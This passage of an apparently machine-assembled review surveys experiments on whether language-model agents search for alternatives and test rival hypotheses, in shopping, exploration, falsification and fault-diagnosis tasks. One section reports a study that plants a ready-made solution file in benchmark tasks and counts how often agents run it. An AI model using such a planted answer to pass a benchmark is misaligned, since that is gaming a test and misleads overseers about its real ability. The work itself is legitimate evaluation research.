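The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources, each lasting one to five rounds. Varying the number of rounds helps separate the explanations, because planning ahead makes no difference in the last round. The joint model, which fitted both values and limits, predicted new choices better than a version that fitted only the values and assumed nearly perfect planning. It also predicted them better than a version that fitted only the limits and took the values from the agent's instructions.

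An agent that contributes little to a shared fund may care little about others, plan badly or discount the future, and different mixtures of these can fit the same choices. The estimates also start by assuming that agents usually plan well, and omit any motive the four weights don't cover.

Short-sighted planning can't explain all of Abels and colleagues' results, however. They also gave the models 15 sets of one-off questions, such as how to divide money with another person. When not told what to value, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in these questions, but almost none in the games. Even in the last round, with no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers had predicted.

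## Do language-model agents look for alternatives before they act?

In the experiments of the previous section, the prompt listed the options. In most real tasks, an agent has to find its own options by searching a website, asking for quotes or looking through files, and decide when to stop. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents usually stopped early, often at the first acceptable option. How much they lost by stopping early depended on how different the options were, and in the best-known result, on accepting first offers, they may have lost nothing.

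### A marketplace run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which one agent shops for each customer and another answers for each business. In the larger version, 100 customers order from 300 restaurants or, in a second dataset, 300 home contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A search returns only names and descriptions, so the customer's agent has to message businesses to learn their prices and extras. It then receives offers and pays for one.

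The customer's utility from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average total price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

Suppose a customer's dishes cost $10 on average, so V is $20. A restaurant that has everything the customer wants gives a utility of 11 if it charges $9 and 9 if it charges $11. A restaurant that charges $8 but has no outdoor seating gives −8. An agent can therefore lose much more utility by not checking the seating than by buying from the first suitable restaurant instead of the cheapest.

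Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small open models. Some agents came close to the highest possible welfare when they were given the three best-matching businesses at the start. The paper names GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* post about the work names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and both Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini also beat a random choice among businesses that had all the right items and extras, so they must have considered price to some extent. Agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves.

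### Taking the first offer

In a separate test, the agent received offers one after another. Every model that completed its purchases took the first offer 60 to 100% of the time, and hardly any took the third. GPT-4o took the first offer every time in at least one version of the test. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, taking the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 purchases. With so few purchases, the differences between models could be due to chance, but the preference for first offers is too consistent across models for chance to explain it.

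List order mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared together in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, preferred the last. An agent given a list sees all three businesses before it chooses, whereas an agent that pays for the first offer may never see the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found a strong bias towards whatever came first, so list order may matter more in other settings.

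Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing. That is a reasonable description of what the agents did, but taking the first offer may not have been a mistake. Bansal and colleagues say that the businesses were identical in the test of list order, but don't say whether they were also identical in the test of offers. If they were, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer, and doing so was the best policy if waiting had any disadvantage at all, for the reasons given in the section on when to stop. The test also can't show whether the agents would have turned down a bad first offer.

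### Longer lists, worse purchases

The evidence of a loss comes from a different experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. For any given search, the longer list includes the businesses on the shorter one, so an agent could simply ignore the rest. But welfare fell for all five models. It fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to the minimum) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft gives rounded totals, which are out of a possible 2,200 or so:

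| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer, 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. This can't fully explain the lost welfare, because the two models that sent the fewest messages lost the least, and Gemini lost about a fifth of its welfare despite contacting nearly every business. The choice of businesses also matters, and Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to ones that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

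Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting unsuitable businesses and taking the first offer make each other worse. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them, and if it accepts, the customer pays for something useless. In the restaurant example, with every price at $10, a suitable purchase is worth +10 and an unsuitable one −10. An agent that always takes the first offer earns 8 on average if 90% of first offers are suitable, but only 2 if 60% are. A moderate fall in the quality of first offers could therefore produce a loss as large as Claude Sonnet 4's.

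This explanation is still a hypothesis. Microsoft also raises the possibility that the models cope badly with long texts. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by making the agent wait until every offer has arrived. Most of the loss should then disappear if taking first offers causes it, but not if long texts are the problem, because the agent would have even more to read.

### When exactly one product is best

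Newer models have the same problem in a test where stopping early clearly leads to a worse choice. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine purpose-built shopping websites on which an agent has to find and buy a product for a user. In each task, exactly one product meets all the user's requirements and is also best on their other preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. Each site has a neutral version and a version that steers buyers towards other products through sponsored listings, biased rankings, hidden charges and similar tactics. The products and their true prices are the same in both.

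Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the steered ones. Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model they tested, five harder tasks with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. With high reasoning effort, it bought the best product 90% of the time on the neutral site. On the steered site, it stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and never bought the best product.

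Each page holds 24 products. If they were in random order, the best of the 24 would on average beat 96% of the catalogue. Stopping after one page would then usually give the user a good product, though it would find the very best only once in 88 tries. Li and colleagues also say that stopping at a few acceptable options is reasonable when the first results are a fair sample. But on the steered site, the seller decides what comes first. The score of zero doesn't measure how much worse the purchases were, because only the very best product counts as a success, and everything the agent bought met the user's firm requirements.

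The neutral result doesn't prove that the agent searched widely there either. An agent can sort and filter the results, and a neutral ranking might put strong products near the top, so a short search could be enough to find one.

Li and colleagues also moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top. With the product in its normal place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Li and colleagues take this to mean that prominence changes how agents treat a product once they have seen it. The same result would also occur if agents judged the product the same way in both places and bought the first acceptable one they found, because they would reach a product near the top before the better ones.

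Some of the failures were misjudgements. Li and colleagues identified 23 runs in which the agent found the best product but rejected it because it had misread or forgotten a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price the user would pay. Agents also tended to prioritise whichever preference the user mentioned first, although the request gave the preferences equal weight. In the 2,112-product tasks, of the products it had looked at, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with the preferences in one order and 41 of 50 with them in the other. This resembles the take-the-best heuristic, with the cues ranked in the order the user mentioned them.

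More capable models resisted steering better. In the general-retail tasks, which had about 70 products each, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product on the steered site at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%. At high effort, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose to 90%, but it was zero with 2,112 products, so success on a short list doesn't reliably predict success on a long one.

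Agents stop early in research work too. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. In one run, an outside program made it test combinations it had skipped, and the conclusion was still to keep the original method. Stopping early would have led to the same answer, but this was clear only after the extra tests.

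### Choosing again and again

When an agent makes the same kind of choice many times, looking for alternatives means occasionally trying an option that has done badly or that it has rarely tried. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had an agent give each of 50 simple sums in turn to one of two peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the agent had to learn this from the results. Before each choice, the prompt showed how often the agent had asked each peer and how often each had been right. It also included a warning that a peer with very few attempts might deserve more.

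Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 times. All three tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and give it nearly all the remaining sums. In many runs, this was the worse peer.

An agent that always picks the peer with the higher observed success rate can get stuck after two questions. Suppose it asks each peer once, and A is wrong while B is right, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. A's observed success rate is now 0%. B's will always stay above 0% because B has already been right once, so the agent never asks A again.

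Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which avoids this trap by giving a bonus to peers it has seldom tried. It picks the peer with the highest value of

success rate + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of questions so far and n is how many of them went to that peer. Suppose that after ten questions B has been right six times out of nine and A has been wrong once. B scores 0.67 + 0.51 = 1.17 and A scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so A gets another chance. Over 50 rounds, UCB mostly asked the better peer but kept checking the other.

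With peers this similar, an agent loses few correct answers by settling early. If it picks a peer at random and stays with it, it gets 2.5 fewer correct answers on average than if it always asked A. If it first asks each peer ten questions and then stays with the leader, it gets about 2 fewer, so the testing gains only half a correct answer. It loses one answer by asking B ten times, and about one more afterwards because the leader is the better peer only about two thirds of the time.

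Choi and colleagues also varied A's success rate from 10% to 90%, keeping B's at 50%. When both peers were right half the time, the models still settled on one of them, which made no difference to the number of correct answers they could expect. But Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly all its questions to A even when A was right only 10% of the time. Asking only A for all 50 rounds would yield 5 correct answers on average, compared with 25 from asking only B. GPT-5 divided its questions more evenly than the other two models in several settings, though it still often settled on one peer too soon.

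In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B had one peer that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 40% of the time. In half its runs, the model still favoured the worse peer at the end. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt cut this to 23%, and giving the model scores that were already calculated cut it to zero. This small model could explore when given a reason to, but it couldn't reliably work out that reason itself.

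*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a game where the agent collects keys and looks for a door on a grid. The agent sees only the squares around it, but can use energy to look further or reveal hidden squares. The stronger models did most of their looking and revealing in the first few steps and then mainly moved, although conditions on the grid changed every 25 steps.

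Looking early is sensible because the agent can use what it learns for longer. Changing conditions are a reason to look again, but energy is limited, and some models that checked more finished less often, though in fewer steps. No model completed more than half the games on any grid size. The pattern shows when agents stop looking, but finding out whether they stop too soon would require a test that forces them to look more.

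### A solution in plain sight

An agent can also come across an alternative without looking for it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution where the agent was likely to see it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email through simulated apps, they added a command to the help page with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

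They then counted how often the solution appeared in the results of the agent's commands, and how often the agent opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in a command. The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks:

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
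| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The solution was in the trace, but in most runs the agents don't seem to have considered it as an option. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" in its reasoning along with Gmail, Spotify and the other apps, then went straight to the phone app.

Ignoring the file lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on Terminal-Bench. The model solved 44.5% of tasks without a planted solution and 55.9% with one. When the prompt instructed it to look for the file and run it, it did so 95% of the time and solved 81.7% of tasks, so it could use the solution when directed to it.

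An agent might ignore the solution because using it looks like cheating or because it suspects a trap. Engländer and colleagues checked for this in runs where the agent never used the solution. They had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning in the three steps after each time the solution appeared. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all in 50% of these runs on Terminal-Bench, 78% on AppWorld and 97% on SWE-Bench. With GLM-4.7 as the agent, the figures were 76%, nearly 100% and 98.5%. In most of the other runs, the agent mentioned the solution without planning to do anything about it. It stated a preference for its own approach in at most 4.9% of runs and never expressed suspicion.

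This evidence covers only reasoning that the agent wrote down, so it can't rule out an unwritten reluctance to use a ready-made answer. But reluctance would not easily explain why gpt-oss-120b used a larger share of the solutions it saw when it reasoned more. On Terminal-Bench, the share rose from 18% at low reasoning effort to 46% at high effort. Unclear file names don't explain the low rate of use either. On SWE-Bench, the rate was 8.4% when the file was named "SOLUTION.sh" and 7% when it was named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md".

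Giving the agent a dedicated file-editing tool made it less likely to use the solution, even though it solved more tasks. In one scaffold on SWE-Bench, the rate at which gpt-oss-120b used the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%, while its success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that with the tool available, the model goes straight to a practised way of editing code instead of examining its surroundings. A practised routine works well on ordinary tasks, so a high success rate doesn't show that an agent would notice a better option.

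gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 both date from 2025, and stronger models may notice more. The gains from extra reasoning on Terminal-Bench point that way, but on AppWorld gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 0.5% of runs at high effort and in none at low or medium effort.

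## Do language-model agents test rival explanations?

An agent can choose an explanation the way it chooses a purchase, by taking the first one that seems good enough. Language-model agents often did this in experiments from 2026. In the experiments that traced the failure most closely, the agents usually had evidence against their explanation but did not work out what it meant, so gathering too little evidence was not always the cause.

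### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason published an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted the rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to think of something like "even numbers going up by two" and try sets such as 8, 10, 12, which always fitted because they were also in increasing order.

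*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 were right eventually. Those who were right first time had proposed 1.79 sets that broke their current hypothesis for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

The trouble with 8, 10, 12 is easy to see in terms of probability. Let A be the hypothesis "even numbers going up by two" and B be "any increasing numbers". A test changes the odds between them as follows:

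odds of A to B after the test = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Here P(result | A) is the probability of the result if A is true. Both hypotheses imply that 8, 10, 12 fits, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many such sets a person tries. The set 1, 2, 3 fits under B but not under A, so one answer decides between them.

However, trying examples that fit your own hypothesis isn't always a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that such examples can expose a hypothesis that is broader than the rule, though not one that is narrower, as in Wason's task. Someone who thinks the rule is "any increasing numbers" when it is "even numbers going up by two" can try 1, 2, 3, expect a yes and get a no. Sets that don't fit this hypothesis, such as 3, 2, 1, would never reveal the error, because they don't fit the rule either.

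### Language models and hidden rules

Jhaveri and colleagues had eight language models play 80 such games each, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each game began with a set of numbers that fitted at least four different rules. The model then guessed the rule and proposed a new set, up to 45 times. Five of the 11 results were:

| Model | Games in which it guessed the rule | Sets that broke its guess, per set that fitted |
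|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 41% | 0.14 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model mostly proposed sets that fitted its current guess, and the models that did so less often tended to find the rule more often. But reasoning made all three Qwen3 models more successful while lowering the figure in the last column, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses. A model also got credit if any of its guesses was right, so trying many hypotheses could make up for testing each one poorly.

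Language models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, suppose that the rule is "vertebrates", and have 20 turns to discover that any animal fits. Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of 100 games, and GPT-5-Nano did worst, at 12%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fitted its own hypothesis, compared with 66 to 82% for models without special training in reasoning. Models with a higher share of such tests tended to find the rule less often (correlation −0.78).

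Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games so that the model's first hypothesis would usually be too narrow. A model in that position needs to test cases outside its hypothesis, so the correlation doesn't show that such tests are best in general.

Testing well wasn't always enough either. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat at some point proposed a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. It did so in a smaller share of the games it won. But lost games always ran for the full 20 turns, which gave it more chances to propose such a rule, so the spelling rules may be a result of being stuck as well as a cause.

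### Turning research traces into graphs

These games isolate one skill. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for that skill in longer tasks. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. Some tasks were workflows, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to identify something hidden, such as the metal ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule or the wiring of a network of resistors.

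To study how the agents reasoned, they turned 626 traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, quoting the words that supported each label. It then went through the trace again and drew arrows between the steps, for example from a hypothesis to its test, from a test to its result, and from an old hypothesis to the one that replaced it. A program could then search the graphs for patterns such as ignored evidence, where no later step uses a result, and untested hypotheses, which have no arrow to a test. Three experts reviewed the labels and arrows in 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them.

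Evidence was ignored in 68% of traces, and 53% contained an untested hypothesis. In 71% the agent never updated a belief, and in only 26% did it revise a hypothesis after evidence against it. The models differed a good deal:

| Share of traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never updated a belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
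| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

A trace counts towards the 68% if the pattern occurs in it even once, so the figure is less bad than it sounds. An agent that collects 22 results per run, with an independent 5% chance of overlooking each one, will overlook at least one in 1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68% of its runs. Longer traces give more opportunities to overlook a result, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer and heaviest tool user, has the highest rate.

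An agent that never updates its belief isn't necessarily making a mistake, since its first explanation may be right. The last row of the table comes closest to counting clear errors, because it covers traces in which the agent found evidence contradicting its hypothesis but neither revised the hypothesis nor proposed another. That happened in a quarter of traces or fewer.

### When one hypothesis was enough

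Agents ignored evidence more often in workflows (82% of traces) than in tasks where they had to identify something hidden (60%), yet they did much better in the workflows. The best agents got close to full marks in molecular simulation with guidance, but even the best scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the tasks that involved identifying ions and molecules.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents reasoned in much the same way across tasks, and that this was adequate for carrying out a workflow but not for separating rival explanations. In the chemistry task, for example, a solution that turns cloudy white when the agent adds chloride may contain silver or lead. If the agent thinks only of silver, adding more chloride will keep producing results that fit. Heating the mixture would distinguish the two, because lead chloride dissolves in hot water and silver chloride doesn't,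 but the agent has no reason to try this unless it has thought of lead. Running a simulation doesn't require the agent to choose between explanations, because it already knows what it is supposed to produce and the steps are standard.

The tasks also differed in how much the agent had to know, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Tests on separate question sets found that two of the three models lacked most of the knowledge needed to work out molecular structures. Some of the failures in that domain may therefore have little to do with how the agents handled rival explanations.

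Ríos-García and colleagues also took tasks that agents solved between 20 and 80% of the time and started new runs from part of an earlier trace. In a workflow for predicting the properties of materials, just one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. In tasks involving ions and molecules, the success rate rose only when the agent received all but the last step or two.

Nearly complete traces from failed runs had the opposite effect. They cut success to 12% or less for ions and molecules, while success in the workflow stayed at 40% or more. This is what would happen if agents adopted the earlier run's hypothesis without retesting it. For ions, another possible reason is that the scaffold reran the earlier steps and the agent has a limited amount of solution, so it may have had too little left to test anything else.

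### Finding faults in cloud systems

Fault diagnosis is closer to the slow web service example from the start, and a wrong explanation there can lead directly to a harmful repair. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models alerts from two cloud systems in which a fault in one component had caused problems in others. Each model had to rank the three most likely causes. In most versions of the task, it could first use tools to explore the dependencies between components. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the right component and type of fault among its three causes in at most 36% of cases for one system and 9% for the other.

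GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the traces for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One, which Riddell and colleagues call "anchoring bias", is fixing on one hypothesis too early. GPT-5 had to apply this label if the model had a chance to explore but mentioned fewer than two reasonable alternatives. It could also apply the label if the model planned to look into other causes and then didn't, without a good reason. Riddell and colleagues plot the frequency for each model but don't state an overall rate. They report that Llama 3.2 (3B) and Command R+ anchored more often than the Qwen models.

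Runs labelled as anchored were right less than 55% as often as other runs, a gap of at least 15 percentage points. Failing to revise a claim after contrary evidence was linked to wrong answers about as strongly.

Part of the link probably comes from the scoring. A run counted as right if any of its three causes was right, so a model that offered three variations on one idea had fewer chances than a model that offered three different ideas. In the easier system, three different random guesses would include the faulty component 30% of the time, against 10% for one guess. Difficult faults may also cause both the lack of ideas and the wrong answer. The study therefore gives a reason to suspect that early commitment causes wrong diagnoses, but it doesn't show how many would have been right if the model had considered more causes. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 104 billion parameters.

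### Curing without diagnosing

A trace from a real system rarely shows whether the agent could have told the rival explanations apart. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial organisms whose workings they knew completely. In each organism, 20 genes influence one another and determine three measurable traits. Each has one hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or an outside signal that is always on. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can block, boost or dampen genes and switch on signals. It has to name the fault before it can try to restore the healthy traits.

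All seven models restored the traits more often than they correctly diagnosed the fault. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the traits in every one and correctly diagnosed the fault in 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored every one but diagnosed 35%, and GPT-5.1 restored 40% and diagnosed 15%.

A simplified case shows how an agent can cure what it can't explain. Suppose gene A switches on gene B, and B raises a trait. The trait is too high, either because A is stuck on or because B is, and blocking a gene overrides the fault:

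| Experiment | Trait if A is stuck on | Trait if B is stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | Normal | Still too high |
| Block B | Normal | Normal |

Blocking B is the safest cure because it works in both cases. For the same reason, an agent that blames B, blocks it and sees the trait return to normal has learned nothing about which gene is at fault. Blocking A would show which one is.

If the agent only has to restore the trait, it loses nothing by stopping at the first explanation, because both explanations lead to the same action. Gogleva and colleagues also asked for the cause, so the wrong explanation counted as an error. A wrong explanation can also cause trouble later. If an agent restarts a slow service and blames heavy traffic, the real cause may be a memory leak that the restart clears for only a few hours, and the service will then slow down again even when traffic is light.

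### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Models that ran more experiments diagnosed better than models that ran fewer. But when Gogleva and colleagues compared different runs of the same model, runs with more experiments than usual were right 26% of the time and runs with fewer were right 29% of the time.

Gogleva and colleagues simulated every fault under every experiment and found that the agent could in principle identify the cause in 53 of the 60 organisms. In 43 organisms, at least one rival fault fitted the initial symptoms and some experiment could rule it out. The agents showed little sign of looking for such experiments, which made up 24.1% of their choices in these organisms, compared with the 19.2% expected from random choice.

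An agent can find a useful experiment by chance if it runs enough of them. Each random experiment has a 19.2% chance of being useful, so 15 of them include at least one useful one about 96% of the time. In 91% of runs on these organisms, the agent obtained a result that separated the true fault from a rival before it gave its diagnosis. Its diagnosis was still right only 30% of the time, although it typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing such a result.

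To find out what went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues took the record of one run for each of the 43 organisms, nearly all by Claude Opus 4.6, and asked all seven models to diagnose the fault from it. They varied how much help the models received:

| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One deciding result, two possible causes and what each predicts | 97–100% |
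| The whole record, two possible causes and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The whole record and two possible causes | 51–74% |
| The whole record only | 37–77% |
| Nothing, so it had to run its own experiments | 9–58% |

The models could find the deciding result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it if they were told what each cause predicted. When they had to derive the predictions themselves, some did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the two-gene example, deriving the predictions means working out that blocking A will change nothing if B is stuck on. An agent that can't do this can't supply either of the probabilities in the formula for the odds, so it can't use the result to judge which cause is likelier.

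There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to work through about 22 experiments under each of two causes. Second, Qwen 3.5 found the right fault 77% of the time when asked an open question but only 53% of the time when choosing between two causes, so a plausible wrong answer in the prompt may have reduced its accuracy more than the missing predictions did. Models stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, which diagnosed faults best in the live runs, may also derive predictions more reliably.

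The models also made the opposite mistake when two causes predicted almost the same result. They recognised only 30 to 53% of the time that the experiment couldn't separate the causes, and otherwise usually chose the one whose prediction was slightly closer to the result. An agent that compares more rival explanations will get more of these uninformative results, and may abandon a correct explanation because of one.

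When the agent had pushed the faulty component both up and down, its diagnosis was right 71% of the time, compared with 4% when it had pushed it in only one direction. Opposite tests may make the cause easier to recognise, or agents may test a component more thoroughly once they suspect it. A simple program that blocked and boosted every gene identified the right fault only 10% of the time on the medium organisms, so running both tests is not enough by itself.

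### Omission or misjudgement?

It is tempting to call every missed cause an omission, on the grounds that the agent never considered the right explanation. Gogleva and colleagues' results suggest that many are misjudgements. When a prompt named both possible causes, the right one was in front of the model, and several models still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time. Reminding these models that the other cause exists would not have helped, because the prompt had already done so. What helped was stating what each cause predicted. (A later section covers procedures that make agents keep several hypotheses in play.)

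Some errors in the live runs do look like omissions. In 108 of the 420 runs, the agent never experimented on the faulty component, and all 108 diagnoses were wrong. They make up about 36% of all wrong diagnoses. Most came from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 together, only 5 of 64 wrong diagnoses came from such runs.

Those counts are a rough guide, because an agent may think of a cause and wrongly dismiss it without an experiment, or experiment on a component without ever suspecting it. The two Claude models tried every gene in every run, so the faulty gene nearly always appears in their traces, whether or not they considered it as an explanation. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that 12 frontier models tended to propose similar hypotheses, so using a second model to look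 for missing explanations may not be enough.

One of the runs is hard to classify. The agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fit the true fault somewhat better than it fit G008, though none was decisive. The agent ran more experiments and then blamed G008. It ran an experiment that clearly ruled G008 out only after committing to that diagnosis. The reading was 0.60, where the diagnosis implied 0.79, but the agent's cure still worked.

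## Why does an agent fail to think of the alternative that matters?

Some of the wrong diagnoses in the previous section came from agents that never experimented on the faulty component. An agent may leave out an alternative at random or systematically. If the omission is random, another attempt may find the alternative, but if it is systematic, every attempt will miss it. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of missing the best repair each time it lists possible repairs. If the misses are random, five fresh lists will all miss it only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. If the agent always misses the best repair in 70% of problems and always finds it in the rest, five lists will still all miss it 70% of the time.

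### What usually works comes to mind first

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people store a rough value for each option, averaged over past occasions, and use it to call a few options to mind. People then work out how good only those few would be in the present case.

In one experiment, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Then they listed every food that had come to mind, and rated how much they liked it in general and how well it would suit that evening. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it, while 49% scored above the midpoint for suitability and 33% below it. But of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for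 suitability and 3% below it.

This method relies on people remembering what they thought of, and nobody knows which foods each person could have thought of but didn't. A second task used a fixed list of options, the months of the year. People first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the points were no help with this. People were a little less likely to think of May, the best answer, if they had learned that it was worth 1 point. In the first version of the experiment, the odds of a month coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high if it had been worth 12 points as if it had been worth 1. Among the months that came to mind, the points made no detectable difference to which one people chose.

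The effect may not extend to losses. When the months lost people points instead of earning them, there was no clear sign that months with smaller losses came to mind more often. The effect also seems hard to suppress. When Morris and colleagues asked people which meal they would least like someone to cook for them, liked foods came to mind over six times as often as disliked foods did when people were asked which meal they would most like.

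Filtering options by their usual value makes sense when time is short. In simulations with 1,000 possible actions, where acting took 25 times as long as evaluating one action, the best number to evaluate was between 2 and 12, unless usual value predicted present value perfectly. Evaluating all 1,000 was never best. Options with a low usual value are less likely to be very valuable now. For example, suppose usual and present value have a correlation of 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. An option with a usual value of 2 has a 1 in 96 chance of being worth at least 3 today, compared with about 1 in 38,000 for an option with a usual value of −1.

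An agent that can evaluate only a few options should start with the ones that usually do well. As a result, it will consistently miss an option that is usually bad but right in the current situation. For example, an agent that has learned that asking the operator nearly always wastes time may not think to ask on the one night when a restart would destroy data.

People can adjust the filter to some extent. Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, gave people five seconds to look at six puzzle pieces. Larger pieces were worth more, but only if they fitted, which people could check by rotating them mentally. People reported thinking about 2.7 pieces on average, and favoured the large ones. In another version, people then chose between two of the pieces. They took 2.6 seconds when both were large and 5.2 seconds when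 both were small, which suggests they had already worked out whether the large ones fitted. In later experiments, where it was more useful to know which pieces to avoid, people thought about the low-value pieces first. So people may think of the alternative that matters when a choice is dangerous, but only if they first recognise the danger.

An agent can overlook an option for reasons other than its low value. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that people tend by default to treat immoral or irrational actions as impossible. This default usually saves effort, but it could also lead them to overlook an action that merely resembles a bad one.

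*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports a related tendency in language models, whose answers shift away from what is statistically likely and towards what is ideal by some standard. The shift appears even for concepts a model has only just learned from its prompt. If the same thing happens when an agent proposes actions, it will tend to propose what a good engineer would ideally do, and may not think of an ugly workaround that happens to be the right answer.

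### One thought at a time

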